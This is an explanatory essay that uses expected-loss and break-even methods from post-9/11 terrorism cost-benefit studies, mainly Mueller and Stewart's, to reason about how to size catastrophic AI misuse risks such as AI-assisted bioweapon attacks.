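# Sizing AI Misuse Risks in Light of Past Terrorism Threat Estimates

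## What does sizing a misuse threat involve?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. There is strong evidence that criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. For catastrophic harm, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists little real-world exposure, and evidence mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. Even so, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons over a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions.

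After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts often predicted mass-casualty terrorism that did not follow, and the United States spent heavily on domestic security in expectation of it. That record might justify lower estimates of catastrophic AI misuse for two reasons. Experts who warn about rare attacks may be prone to threat inflation, meaning that they present a danger as more likely or more harmful than the evidence supports, which would be a reason to discount new warnings. Attacks that kill thousands may also be very rare, which would be a reason to start any estimate low. Neither reason is conclusive, because experts who were wrong about al-Qaeda could still be right about AI, and AI could remove whatever has kept large attacks rare.

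### Expected loss

To size a threat is to put a number, or at least a range, on its expected loss: the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, usually per year. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, apply to terrorism the methods that regulators use for other hazards. They calculate what a security measure is worth like this:

benefit = probability of a successful attack without the measure × loss from the attack × risk reduction

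Risk reduction is the share of the expected loss that a measure removes. On a dangerous bend in a road, for example, warning signs make accidents rarer and a crash barrier makes them less damaging. Either is worth installing if it costs less than the losses it averts.

In an invented example, a railway station faces a 1-in-500 chance each year of a successful bombing that would kill 250 people and do $1.5 billion of other damage. To add deaths to dollars, an analyst needs the value of a statistical life, which is the amount regulators assign to avoiding one expected death. It values small reductions in risk across many people rather than any particular person's life. For example, a rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people avoids one expected death a year. The US Department of Transportation sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base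 year of 2025. Rounded to $14 million, that puts the 250 deaths at $3.5 billion and the whole loss at $5 billion. At a 1-in-500 chance each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. New bag checks that would remove 30 percent of that loss are worth $3 million a year, so the station should buy them if they cost $2 million a year but not if they cost $6 million.

The same calculation also works in reverse. If the checks cost $6 million, they would pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of a successful bombing were at least 1 in 250. Analysts call this break-even analysis, which means working out how much harm a measure must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost. It suits terrorism because nobody can say how likely an attack is, but people can at least argue about whether the chance is plausibly higher than the break-even figure.

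Mueller and Stewart cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security that valued a life at about $7 million in 2013 dollars, and perhaps twice that for risks people especially dread. Using $7 million instead of $14 million reduces the benefit of the bag checks to $1.95 million, so even the $2 million version narrowly fails to justify its cost. The probability, which is what most disputes about terrorism and AI misuse are about, has a much larger effect. The checks are worth $300,000 a year if the true chance is 1 in 5,000, and $30 million if it is 1 in 50.

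### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Breaking the probability into parts can make it less of a guess. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, splits terrorism risk into three terms. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it occurs. Consequence is the expected size of the damage if there is any. Multiplying the three terms gives the expected loss. For the invented station, a 1-in-100 chance of an attempt, a 1-in-5 chance that the attempt succeeds and a loss of $5 billion give the same $10 million a year as before.

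RAND defines a threat as requiring both intent and capability. A group that hates the station but cannot build a bomb is not a threat to it, and neither is a demolition firm that has explosives but no intent to attack. RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three terms. Nobody can study the plans of a group they don't know exists, whereas engineers can study how a roof responds to a blast.

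The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted this split as a way to organise information but rejected plain multiplication as a way to calculate terrorism risk. The product is true by the ordinary rules of probability, but analysts can get it wrong if they estimate each term on its own, or change one and hold the others still. Those methods work for storms, which don't respond to defences, but terrorists look for soft targets. If the station introduces bag checks, the bombers may go to the bus terminal instead, in which case the checks deliver little of the $3 million benefit. Or they may give up, and the benefit is larger than $3 million.

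An estimate of risk has to state what the defender is doing. *Danger Zone*, an overview of terrorism risk methods from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, draws on statistical decision theory to define risk in the strict sense as the average loss that follows from an action, which makes it a property of the action rather than the place. Likewise, an AI model's misuse risk with safeguards and its misuse risk without them are different quantities, so a figure that leaves the safeguards unstated is hard to use.

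Expected loss has its own weakness, because an average can give very different threats the same value. The station bombing has an expected toll of half a death a year, and so does a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Few governments would treat the two alike. RAND uses averages for simplicity but acknowledges that they often misrepresent rare and extreme events, and that estimates of the extremes depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

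### Measuring what AI adds

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in ten of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10 percent likely will happen. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. Ten years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a forecast of 50 percent a year, because that forecast gives such a run a probability of about one in a thousand. They are almost no evidence against a forecast of 1 percent a year, which makes such a run about 90 percent likely.

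Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the term most commonly means a change in human capability attributable to AI access, and notes that safety researchers care mainly about whether the change creates or amplifies risk. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who have, for example, only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes reporting the result as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so that 1 means no uplift and 5 means people do five times as well. This ratio helps in comparing studies, but sizing a threat also requires the starting level, because a fivefold gain could raise someone's chance of success from 10 percent to 50 percent or from one in a million to five in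 a million.

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what would exist without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They ask how much these models increase misuse beyond what is possible with closed models or older tools such as web search. Marginal risk is measured across a society, while uplift is measured for an individual, so a model could give great uplift to a million law-abiding students and add hardly any marginal risk.

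### Four claims that people run together

Public argument about AI and weapons often slides between four different statements:

1. A model can supply dangerous information.
2. The information helps a person do something harmful that they could not otherwise do.
3. Someone tries an attack.
4. The attack does great harm.

Each needs its own evidence. Tests of models help show whether they can supply information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a study in which one model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such tests don't show whether a person with the model gets further in a real laboratory. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from the studies so far that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, while hands-on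 skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers. Tests of models also can't settle whether anyone will try, which is a question about motives. The harm from an attempt depends on materials, production, delivery and the response. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of software that designs new toxins, which is a problem only if somebody can then make and distribute them.

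A made-up example shows how much the later links matter. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to commit mass murder with some difficult weapon, that 1 in 100 of them tries in a given year, and that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That makes ten attempts a year and one success per century. A model that triples the chance of success raises the rate to three per century. If the better odds also persuade ten times as many people to try, the rate is thirty per century, and the tripling, which a laboratory study could have detected, accounts for less of the rise than the extra attempts do. If would-be killers instead lack the patience for a project that takes months, attempts stay at ten a year or fall. A benchmark score does not determine any of these figures. Bengio and colleagues identify the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence on biological and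 chemical misuse, and think it unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Amodei separates the claim that models can help a person carry out an attack from the claim that somebody will attack. Sceptics of the first claim initially argued that models offered nothing beyond Google, and then that they could not help with a project from start to finish. Amodei answers the second argument by citing Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, when models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Amodei offers no measurement for the claim that somebody will attack, only the argument that someone among millions of people will probably have the motive sooner or later.

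### Two ways to be wrong

Overestimating a threat wastes money and, in the case of AI, also hinders useful work. Some of the abilities that could help a weapon-maker also help medical researchers, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily restrict the harmful uses without hampering the legitimate ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They still favour restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted restriction exists. The direct expense can be modest; Amodei puts the filters that block weapons-related answers at close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A rule that kept biologists away from good tools would do far more harm, and most of it would not appear in any budget because nobody records the drugs that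 laboratories fail to find.

Underestimating a threat leaves people exposed, in some cases permanently. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A government that waits for proof of harm before acting can therefore restrict only later models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

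Even when a misuse threat could kill millions of people, sizing it requires an estimate of how likely that outcome is. A very large loss makes a small probability worth acting on. But judging a danger by its worst outcome while ignoring the likelihood, which psychologists call probability neglect, justifies unlimited spending on every danger with a bad enough worst case, and there are many of those.

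### Why compare AI misuse with terrorism?

Terrorism is a closer match to catastrophic misuse of AI than floods or car crashes, which are not deliberate and have long statistical records. Terrorist attacks are rare and deliberate, and the attackers adapt to defences. In the biological case the two threats overlap almost entirely, because the feared event is a terrorist attack carried out with expert advice from an AI. Anyone can also now check the terrorism forecasts made over the quarter of a century since 2001.

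The main doubt about the comparison is that AI may remove the obstacles that kept past harm low. Amodei argues that mass killing with a pathogen has required both ability and motive, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to do it probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, whereas the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. The few exceptions include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A model that can guide an ordinary person through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give the loner a virologist's ability, but he would still lack the reasons a virologist has to refrain.

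Mueller and Stewart, writing in 2014, conceded that past frequencies need not persist, but said that anyone who expects a break must show why terrorists would suddenly become much more capable. Amodei tries to do so, and his argument is better than most post-2001 forecasters had because it names a mechanism. Whether it succeeds depends on why would-be mass killers failed in the past. If they mainly lacked knowledge, the low base rate is becoming outdated. If they could not handle the physical work, or if hardly anyone wanted that kind of attack enough to spend months on it, much of the base rate still applies. Amodei calls the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors choose to do the "best objection". He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he considers the gap "very flimsy protection". The terrorism record is a fair guide to how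 often people have tried such attacks, but a much poorer guide to how often they would succeed with expert help, or how many more would try if they knew that help was available.

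## Did homeland security spending after 9/11 pay for itself?

The increase in homeland security spending after 9/11 probably did not pay for itself as a whole, unless it prevented an attack of that size every few years. Some of the cheaper measures probably did. Both conclusions rest mainly on work by John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia. The Department of Homeland Security had published hardly any analysis of this kind, and the National Research Council found the department's methods for analyzing terrorism inadequate.

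Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* divides the increase in federal homeland security spending since 2001, about $32 billion a year by 2007, by the estimated number of lives it saved each year. The result is $64 million to $600 million per life saved, while American regulators at the time usually accepted $1 million to $10 million. But that range assumes the spending saved roughly 50 to 500 lives a year, and nobody could observe the true number. Their later papers use break-even analysis instead.

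### How many attacks would justify $75 billion a year?

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that domestic counterterrorism cost about $25 billion a year before the attacks, in 2010 dollars, and that the figure rose by $75 billion over the next decade. Federal homeland security programmes account for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. To find out what would justify it, they rearrange the benefit formula:

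attacks needed per year = cost of the measure / (risk reduction × loss per attack)

They base their estimates of an attack's losses on real attacks. The 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas, which killed 13 people, caused about $100 million in losses, nearly all from deaths and injuries. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people but cost about $500 million, because the hunt for the bombers disrupted a city that produces nearly $1 billion a day. They put the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 commuters, at $5 billion, although most estimates are around $2 billion or $3 billion. For 9/11 they use $200 billion: $20 billion for the lives lost, $30 billion for physical damage, and most of the rest for lost economic output.

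For risk reduction, they assume that the older security measures and a more watchful public remove 45 percent of the risk between them, and that the new spending removes another 50 percent. Their table also covers other values:

| Attack on the scale of | Loss per attack | Attacks needed a year at 10% risk reduction | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood | $100 million | 7,500 | 1,500 | 750 |
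| Boston | $500 million | 1,500 | 300 | 150 |
| London | $5 billion | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

These are the attacks that would have to occur in a country with no counterterrorism measures, and the new spending has to stop only some of them to pay for itself. Suppose that terrorists would mount 300 Boston-size attacks a year, and that security works by stopping attacks rather than making them less damaging. The older measures and the public would stop 135, the new spending would stop 150, and 15 would succeed. The new spending must stop 150 whatever the risk reduction, because that number is its cost divided by the loss from one attack. The risk reduction determines how many attacks terrorists must attempt for the new spending to stop that many. For attacks on the scale of 9/11, terrorists would have to mount three every four years, and the new spending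 would have to stop three every eight years.

Terrorist attacks vary in size, so the benefits of preventing them have to be added together. If the United States had no security and suffered one attack like 9/11 every ten years, one like the London bombing every year and ten like the Boston bombing every year, the attacks would cost an average of $30 billion a year. That would be far more terrorism than the country has ever had. Preventing half of it would be worth $15 billion a year, a fifth of the new spending.

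The $75 billion also excludes private security spending, insurance premiums, passengers' time in airport queues and other losses to the economy. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put these at another $57 billion for 2009 alone. Including them would raise every number in the table by about three-quarters. The losses include deaths, because the delays and extra cost of flying lead some people to drive instead. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this causes 500 more road deaths a year.

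### Why an earlier paper said 1,667 attacks

Mueller and Stewart's earlier conference paper, *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), concluded that the same $75 billion would have to deal with 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in New York's Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to explode. That is more than four a day, and over five times the 300 Boston-size attacks in the 2014 paper.

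Both papers use the same cost, so their answers differ because of the other two inputs, the loss from an attack and the risk reduction. The 2011 calculation divides $75 billion by the product of $100 million and 0.45, which gives 1,667. Raising the loss to $500 million reduces the answer to 333, and then raising the risk reduction to 50 percent reduces it to 300. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the assumed loss.

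Both papers use the failed Times Square bomb as an example, but with different damage estimates. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart thought it would probably have done tens of millions of dollars of damage, and called $100 million a high estimate for a small successful attack. In 2014, drawing on the Boston bombing, they raised the estimate for the Times Square bomb to roughly $500 million. In the journal version of the 2011 work, they had already conceded that the damage could have been higher, and its summary gives a second figure of 167 attacks at $1 billion each. They had less evidence for changing their estimates of risk reduction, which they did not measure in either paper. In 2011 they credited the older measures and the public with 50 percent and the new spending with 45 percent, and in 2014 they swapped the two numbers.

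The wording of the 2011 claim makes the test sound harder than it is. Mueller and Stewart wrote that the spending would have to "deter, prevent, foil, or protect against" 1,667 attacks, but their formula gives the number that would occur without security. The new spending would have to stop 45 percent of those, or 750. Quoting 1,667 as the number of plots the authorities must foil more than doubles the requirement. The 2014 paper separates the two quantities and is the better one to cite. It still requires foiling 150 Boston bombings a year, or nearly three a week.

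### Comparing the requirement with the record

Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases that came to light in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. These terrorists killed 19 people, 16 with guns and three with homemade bombs. Some plotters hoped to topple large buildings or bring down the Brooklyn Bridge, but Mueller and Stewart judge that they were far from able to do so. Others had plans as small as setting off a grenade in a shopping-mall bin. Even if all 54 cases would have become attacks the size of the Boston Marathon bombing without the new security spending, which Mueller and Stewart think implausible, the total loss would have been $27 billion over twelve years. That is a little over $2 billion a year, or 3 percent of the annual cost of the new spending.

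Their assumptions about risk reduction allow a second check. If all security measures together remove 95 percent of the risk, and 50 of those percentage points come from the new spending, then the new spending prevents $10 of harm for every $1 of harm that still occurs. The Fort Hood and Boston attacks caused a combined $600 million or so in harm, so the new spending would have prevented about $6 billion over twelve years, or $500 million a year. To justify $75 billion a year, it would have had to prevent about $1,500 of harm for every $1 that occurred.

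Neither check works as well for very large attacks. If terrorists had attempted three 9/11s every four years, or nine in twelve years, security that stops 95 percent of such attacks would have had a better than even chance of stopping all nine. So the absence of a second 9/11 does not show that the spending was wasted. Stronger evidence of waste is that none of the 54 known cases came close to being a foiled 9/11.

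Later counts are similar. *Chasing Ghosts* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) raises the number of cases to about 62, involving around 100 plotters, and puts an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at about one in 4 million. A later analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute uses spending totals compiled by the Stimson Center. The federal government spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism after 9/11, of which $978.5 billion went to homeland security and most of the rest to military operations abroad. Terrorists of all ideologies killed 172 people on American soil from 2002 to 2017. If each life saved is valued at $15 million, the homeland security programmes would have had to save 65,233 lives, or 4,077 a year, to break even.

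The Cato figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts only deaths. That matters little for a shooting, but deaths account for only a tenth of the $200 billion in losses that Mueller and Stewart estimate for 9/11. With all of those losses counted, the same $978.5 billion would break even if it prevented one 9/11 about every three years. That is still a high threshold, but much lower than saving 4,077 lives a year, which is more than the death toll of one 9/11 annually. The Cato analysis also counts all homeland security spending rather than the increase since 2001.

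Terrorism insurance prices also provide some evidence about the risk, because insurers lose money if they underestimate it. Mueller and Stewart report that the median premium on a $303 million property was $9,541 in 2009. If insurers charged at least the expected loss, they thought the yearly chance of losing such a building to terrorists was below one in 30,000. However, the federal government had agreed to share large terrorism losses with insurers, so the premium probably understates the danger of the biggest attacks.

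Britain may face a greater internal threat than the United States but spends proportionately much less than half as much on homeland security, according to Mueller and Stewart, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014). Canada and Australia also spend less than half as much. The comparison suggests that the United States didn't have to spend as much as it did. It doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had spent at British levels, since the two countries may attract different attackers.

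### Which measures were worth the money?

We can't infer much about any particular programme from a verdict on the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart also tested the counterterrorism work of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which cost about $3 billion a year. On their generous assumption that this work alone removes 90 percent of the risk, it breaks even if terrorists would otherwise carry out one attack like 9/11 every 60 years, or six or seven like the London bombings every decade. If it removes only 50 percent, it breaks even at one 9/11 every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart don't decide whether the work is worth its cost, because some people will find one 9/11 in 60 years plausible and others will regard 9/11 as a freak event. Twelve years without such an attack can't settle the question, because even if one came every 60 years on average, about four in five twelve-year periods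 would pass without one.

Stewart and Mueller (2013) built a more detailed model for aviation in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. They examined three ways to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a building. The first is air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. The second is armed pilots, volunteers whom the government trains to carry guns in the cockpit. The third is secondary barriers, light gates that block the way to the cockpit whenever someone opens its reinforced door during a flight.

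A new security measure reduces risk only by stopping hijackings that other measures would miss, so Stewart and Mueller first estimated how likely the other measures were to stop one. They counted 11 checks before boarding, including intelligence work, no-fly lists and checkpoint screening, and assumed each had a 10 percent chance of stopping the plot. A hijacker's chance of getting past all 11 is therefore 0.9 to the 11th power, or 31 percent. On board, they gave passengers a 5 percent chance of stopping him, the crew 10 percent, any other police officers 1 percent and the reinforced door 75 percent. Together, these measures leave the hijacker with about a 7 percent chance of success.

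Stewart and Mueller then added each measure separately. Air marshals may be on only about 5 percent of flights, but Stewart and Mueller doubled that because marshals favour risky flights, and assumed that a marshal on board almost always stops the attack. Marshals then stop a tenth of the remaining 7 percent, which Stewart and Mueller rounded up to 1 percentage point. Barriers as effective as the door stop three-quarters of what remains, or 5 points. Armed pilots on a quarter of flights stop about 2 points. Stewart and Mueller assumed a loss of $50 billion, in the middle of a range from $10 billion, for an attack like the one on the Pentagon, to $100 billion, half the cost of 9/11.

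The other big expense they studied was the full-body scanner, which looks for explosives and weapons under passengers' clothes. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) assumed that the scanners reduce risk by 5 to 10 percent and that a suicide bomber who destroys an airliner causes a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges and found that, on average, the scanners pay for themselves only if more than one attack that would otherwise succeed originates from American airports every two years. For 90 percent certainty that the scanners pay for themselves, there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 such attacks a year.

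The last column of this table is the cost divided by the loss, which is the number of attacks each measure would have to stop by itself.

| Measure | Cost a year | Assumed risk reduction | Loss per attack | Attacks needed without the measure | Attacks it must itself stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI counterterrorism | $3 billion | 90% | $200 billion | 1 in 60 years | 1 in 67 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | $50 billion | 2.4 a year | 1 in 42 years |
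| Body scanners | $1.2 billion | 5–10% | $26 billion (midpoint) | more than 1 in 2 years | 1 in 22 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | $50 billion | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 2,300 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | $50 billion | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 3,700 years |

Air marshals would pay for themselves if they stopped one $50 billion hijacking every 42 years. But Stewart and Mueller think other defences would stop nearly every hijacking that a marshal would, so marshals would make the difference in only about 1 percent of serious hijackings. The case against marshals depends heavily on that estimate, but even if both the risk reduction and the loss were doubled, there would have to be more than one attack every two years for marshals to break even. Stewart and Mueller suggest instead fitting barriers to every aircraft, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting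 marshals by three-quarters, for $357.5 million a year in total. Restoring the other $900 million for marshals would reduce the risk by only another 0.1 of a percentage point.

The same distinction explains a disagreement about scanners. FindLaw's *How to Think About the Tiny Cancer Risk Posed by Airport Scanners* argues that X-ray scanners would be justified if they caught or deterred one otherwise successful attacker per decade. It compares the lives saved with the deaths from cancer that the scans might cause, but leaves out the scanners' financial cost. Ten years of scanning costs $12 billion, so preventing one attack would still justify the scanners if the attack would have cost $26 billion, but not if it would have cost $2 billion, roughly the value of 300 passengers' lives. The two analyses differ mainly in how many attacks they credit the scanners with stopping. If scanners stop only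 5 to 10 percent of otherwise successful bombers, there would have to be one or two such bombers every year for the scanners to stop one per decade.

Stewart and Mueller give some reasons for their low figure. Swabs for traces of explosive might catch the same bombers as scanners would. Official auditors doubted that a scanner would have found the bomb a passenger hid in his underwear on a 2009 flight to the United States. Small bombs often fail, and airliners have landed safely with large holes in them. These are good reasons to think that scanners add less than they seem to, but they don't establish that the figure is between 5 and 10 percent.

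Stewart and Mueller acknowledge another weakness in the aviation model. It multiplies the chances together, which assumes that each defence fails independently of the others. But an industry study found that a trained and armed team could take over the cockpit within seconds while the door was open, so passengers, crew and marshals might all be too slow for the same reason. A barrier would then be more valuable than the model suggests, and marshals possibly less valuable.

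Cox (2008) and Brown and Cox (2011) also object to the whole approach, sharing the National Research Council's concern that attackers adapt. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are neither clever nor adaptive, and cite a study that found Islamist militants in Britain and Spain prone to mistakes and slow to learn. They add that break-even analysis doesn't require a forecast of attacks. This answers only half of the criticism, because the analysis still requires an estimate of how much the spending reduces risk, which also depends on how attackers respond.

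### Objections and replies

Some people argue that the authorities have stopped many plots that they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart reply that police agencies usually publicise their successes. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked officials for examples of secret foiled plots, even in general terms, and received none. Mueller and Stewart also consider whether prosecutors hide terrorism cases behind lesser charges such as immigration offences. By one FBI estimate, only a quarter of terrorism cases lead to terrorism charges. But none of the suspects who served short sentences on minor charges and were then released appears in the later list of plots. Even if the true number of plots were four times the known number, there would be 18 a year, most of them small, compared with the 150 Boston bombings that would have to be foiled for the spending to pay for itself.

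Deterrence is harder to assess, because an attack that nobody plans leaves no trace. Mueller and Stewart argue that a determined attacker who finds one target guarded can easily choose another, as when terrorists pick army recruiting offices in cities instead of well-defended bases. This is persuasive about guards and barriers but less so about detective work, which pursues the attacker rather than protecting a particular target. They also point out that there were few plots in the months and years just after 9/11, before most of the new measures were working. But the United States drove al-Qaeda from its base in Afghanistan soon after the attacks, and that may be why so few plots followed. If so, domestic spending still doesn't explain the quiet years, but those years are also poor evidence that the original danger was small.

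Mueller and Stewart also respond to a related argument, that the police catch the foolish terrorists while the clever ones escape. They ask why the clever ones then did nothing for more than a decade, and suggest that intelligent people with a grievance may realise that killing random civilians would damage their cause. Twelve years of inaction is long enough to rule out a large population of capable terrorists who are ready to act, but not a capable group that appears once in a generation, and the FBI calculation depends on such a group.

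Public dread is a real harm, and people may reasonably want to spend more to avoid a frightening death than an ordinary one. Mueller and Stewart answer that not every attack spreads fear, and they point to Fort Hood, which caused little lasting alarm and hardly any economic damage. They also argue that officials should weigh risks by their average cost, as federal guidance recommends, because a dollar spent on calming fear can't save a life elsewhere. Rejecting that principle wouldn't change the result much, because the loss figures for Boston and 9/11 already include cancelled trips and lost business, which make up the largest part of the 9/11 total. The figures still leave out fear that doesn't affect spending or output.

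Another way to allow for dread is to put a higher value on each life lost to terrorism. In the 2014 paper, Mueller and Stewart report that the study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended doubling the usual figure. In the study itself, *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) write more tentatively of "possibly doubling the value". Most of the 15 surveys they reviewed put the adjustment for different kinds of risk below a factor of two, and only one covered terrorism. In that survey, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi Looks at Values Assigned to Fatalities*, Americans valued preventing terrorism deaths almost twice as highly as preventing deaths from natural disasters, but no more highly than preventing deaths in traffic accidents.

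Doubling the value placed on each life has little effect on the results for large attacks. It raises the cost of 9/11 from $200 billion to $220 billion, which lowers the break-even rate from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.68. The Boston bombing killed three people, so its cost rises by about 4 percent. The change matters most for shootings, because deaths account for most of the loss. For attacks like Fort Hood, the break-even rate falls from 1,500 a year to about 800.

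The most serious financial objection is that the 9/11 attacks led the United States into wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and none of the break-even figures include their cost. Mueller and Stewart accept that if an attack set off another war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the new security spending would break even at roughly one such attack every thirty years. They reply that anyone who fears an overreaction should look for ways to restrain it, which would be much cheaper than spending tens of billions of dollars a year on protection. In the 2014 paper they add that security spending did not replace war after 2001, because the country did both. That is a fair criticism of the government, but a security planner who expects the next president to respond to a large attack with a war still has good reason to count the war among the losses.

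### How much of this is measured?

The budgets and death tolls come from records, and the direct damage from past attacks is fairly well documented, but estimates of the indirect damage vary by a factor of two or more. The figures for risk reduction (50 percent for the new spending, 90 percent for the FBI and 10 percent for each airport check) are judgments, not measurements, and Stewart and Mueller call their own estimates of effectiveness "uncertain and subjective". The closest the 2014 paper comes to outside support is a RAND study of shopping centres, which found that reporting suspicious packages reduced risk by 60 percent, while costly bag searches at the entrances reduced it by 15 percent. That supports the idea that cheap measures provide most of the risk reduction, but the study did not measure how well intelligence agencies find plots.

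Mueller is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, which generally favours smaller government, and he belonged to the Stimson Center group whose totals Cato's later analysis used. In 2013 he and Stewart joined a Cato colleague in opposing the scanners in formal comments to the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that runs airport screening. Those comments, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013), describe the existing cost-benefit analyses of scanners as independent and unchallenged, although Mueller and Stewart had written one of them. The Cato affiliation is a reason to check the pair's inputs, most of which lean in favour of the spending. Mueller and Stewart leave out large costs, use high estimates of damage and credit the new programmes with more success than anyone has demonstrated.

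For ordinary bombings and shootings, no plausible change to the judgments would justify the $75 billion. Even security that prevented every attack would be worth the money only if there would otherwise be 150 attacks a year like the Boston bombing. For attacks as large as 9/11, the answer depends on how often capable groups would have tried. For a nuclear bomb in a city, about one attack every thirty years could be enough to justify the spending. But most of the money went on defences against much smaller attacks, and Mueller and Stewart point out that anyone mainly worried about nuclear terrorism should spend on preventing nuclear attacks.

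## How sound were the US government's own terrorism risk estimates?

Most official estimates were too weak to justify the decisions officials based on them. In 2010 the National Research Council reviewed the risk analysis methods of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and found that only those for natural disasters were yet adequate for supporting decisions. Some outside work for the department was more careful, but it estimated only how effective a security rule would have to be to be worthwhile, and that estimate varied tenfold depending on the assumptions.

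### How break-even analysis entered security regulation

An executive order President Clinton signed in 1993 requires federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of any rule that affects the economy by $100 million a year or more. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews the analysis and can send the rule back. DHS issued 13 such rules in its first five years, at a total cost of at least $4 billion a year. In *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, Belcore and Ellig (2008) graded the department's published analyses of those rules and found most of them seriously incomplete. They read only public documents, so officials may have done better work in private, and they did not try to judge whether the rules made anyone safer.

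Break-even analysis let the department publish a calculation without a defensible estimate of how many attacks a rule would stop. Jennifer Baxter, whose consulting firm analysed border rules for the department, gave a Belfer Center talk on the problem titled *Homeland Security: Benefit-Cost Analysis without Estimating Benefits*.

Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, note that security rules had mostly not undergone the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport, environmental and safety rules. They criticise the department's break-even calculations for leaving key assumptions implicit. They also suggest steps towards comparing costs and benefits more explicitly, though they expect this to be difficult.

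### A border rule, step by step

The most detailed public example concerns travel documents. In 2007 American citizens could still drive home from Canada or Mexico without a passport. Congress had told the department to check identity and citizenship more reliably, and its border agency proposed that everyone carry a passport, a passport card or a trusted-traveller card. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated what they call the critical risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in terrorism losses that would pay for the rule:

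critical risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule / expected yearly loss from terrorism without the rule

The agency's preferred version cost $360 million a year. That covered the documents, the trips people would no longer take, and new equipment and inspections at the border. Under other versions of the rule and other forecasts of border traffic, the cost ranged from $260 million to $520 million.

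LaTourrette and Willis estimated the expected loss with a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The firm also sponsored the RAND centre that carried out the study. The model covers 37 kinds of attack on more than 3,000 targets. Twice a year the firm gathers experts to judge how likely an attack is and which cities, targets and weapons terrorists would choose. Physical models of blasts, fires and toxic releases are then used to estimate the damage. The standard estimate was an annual average of 450 deaths, 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption.

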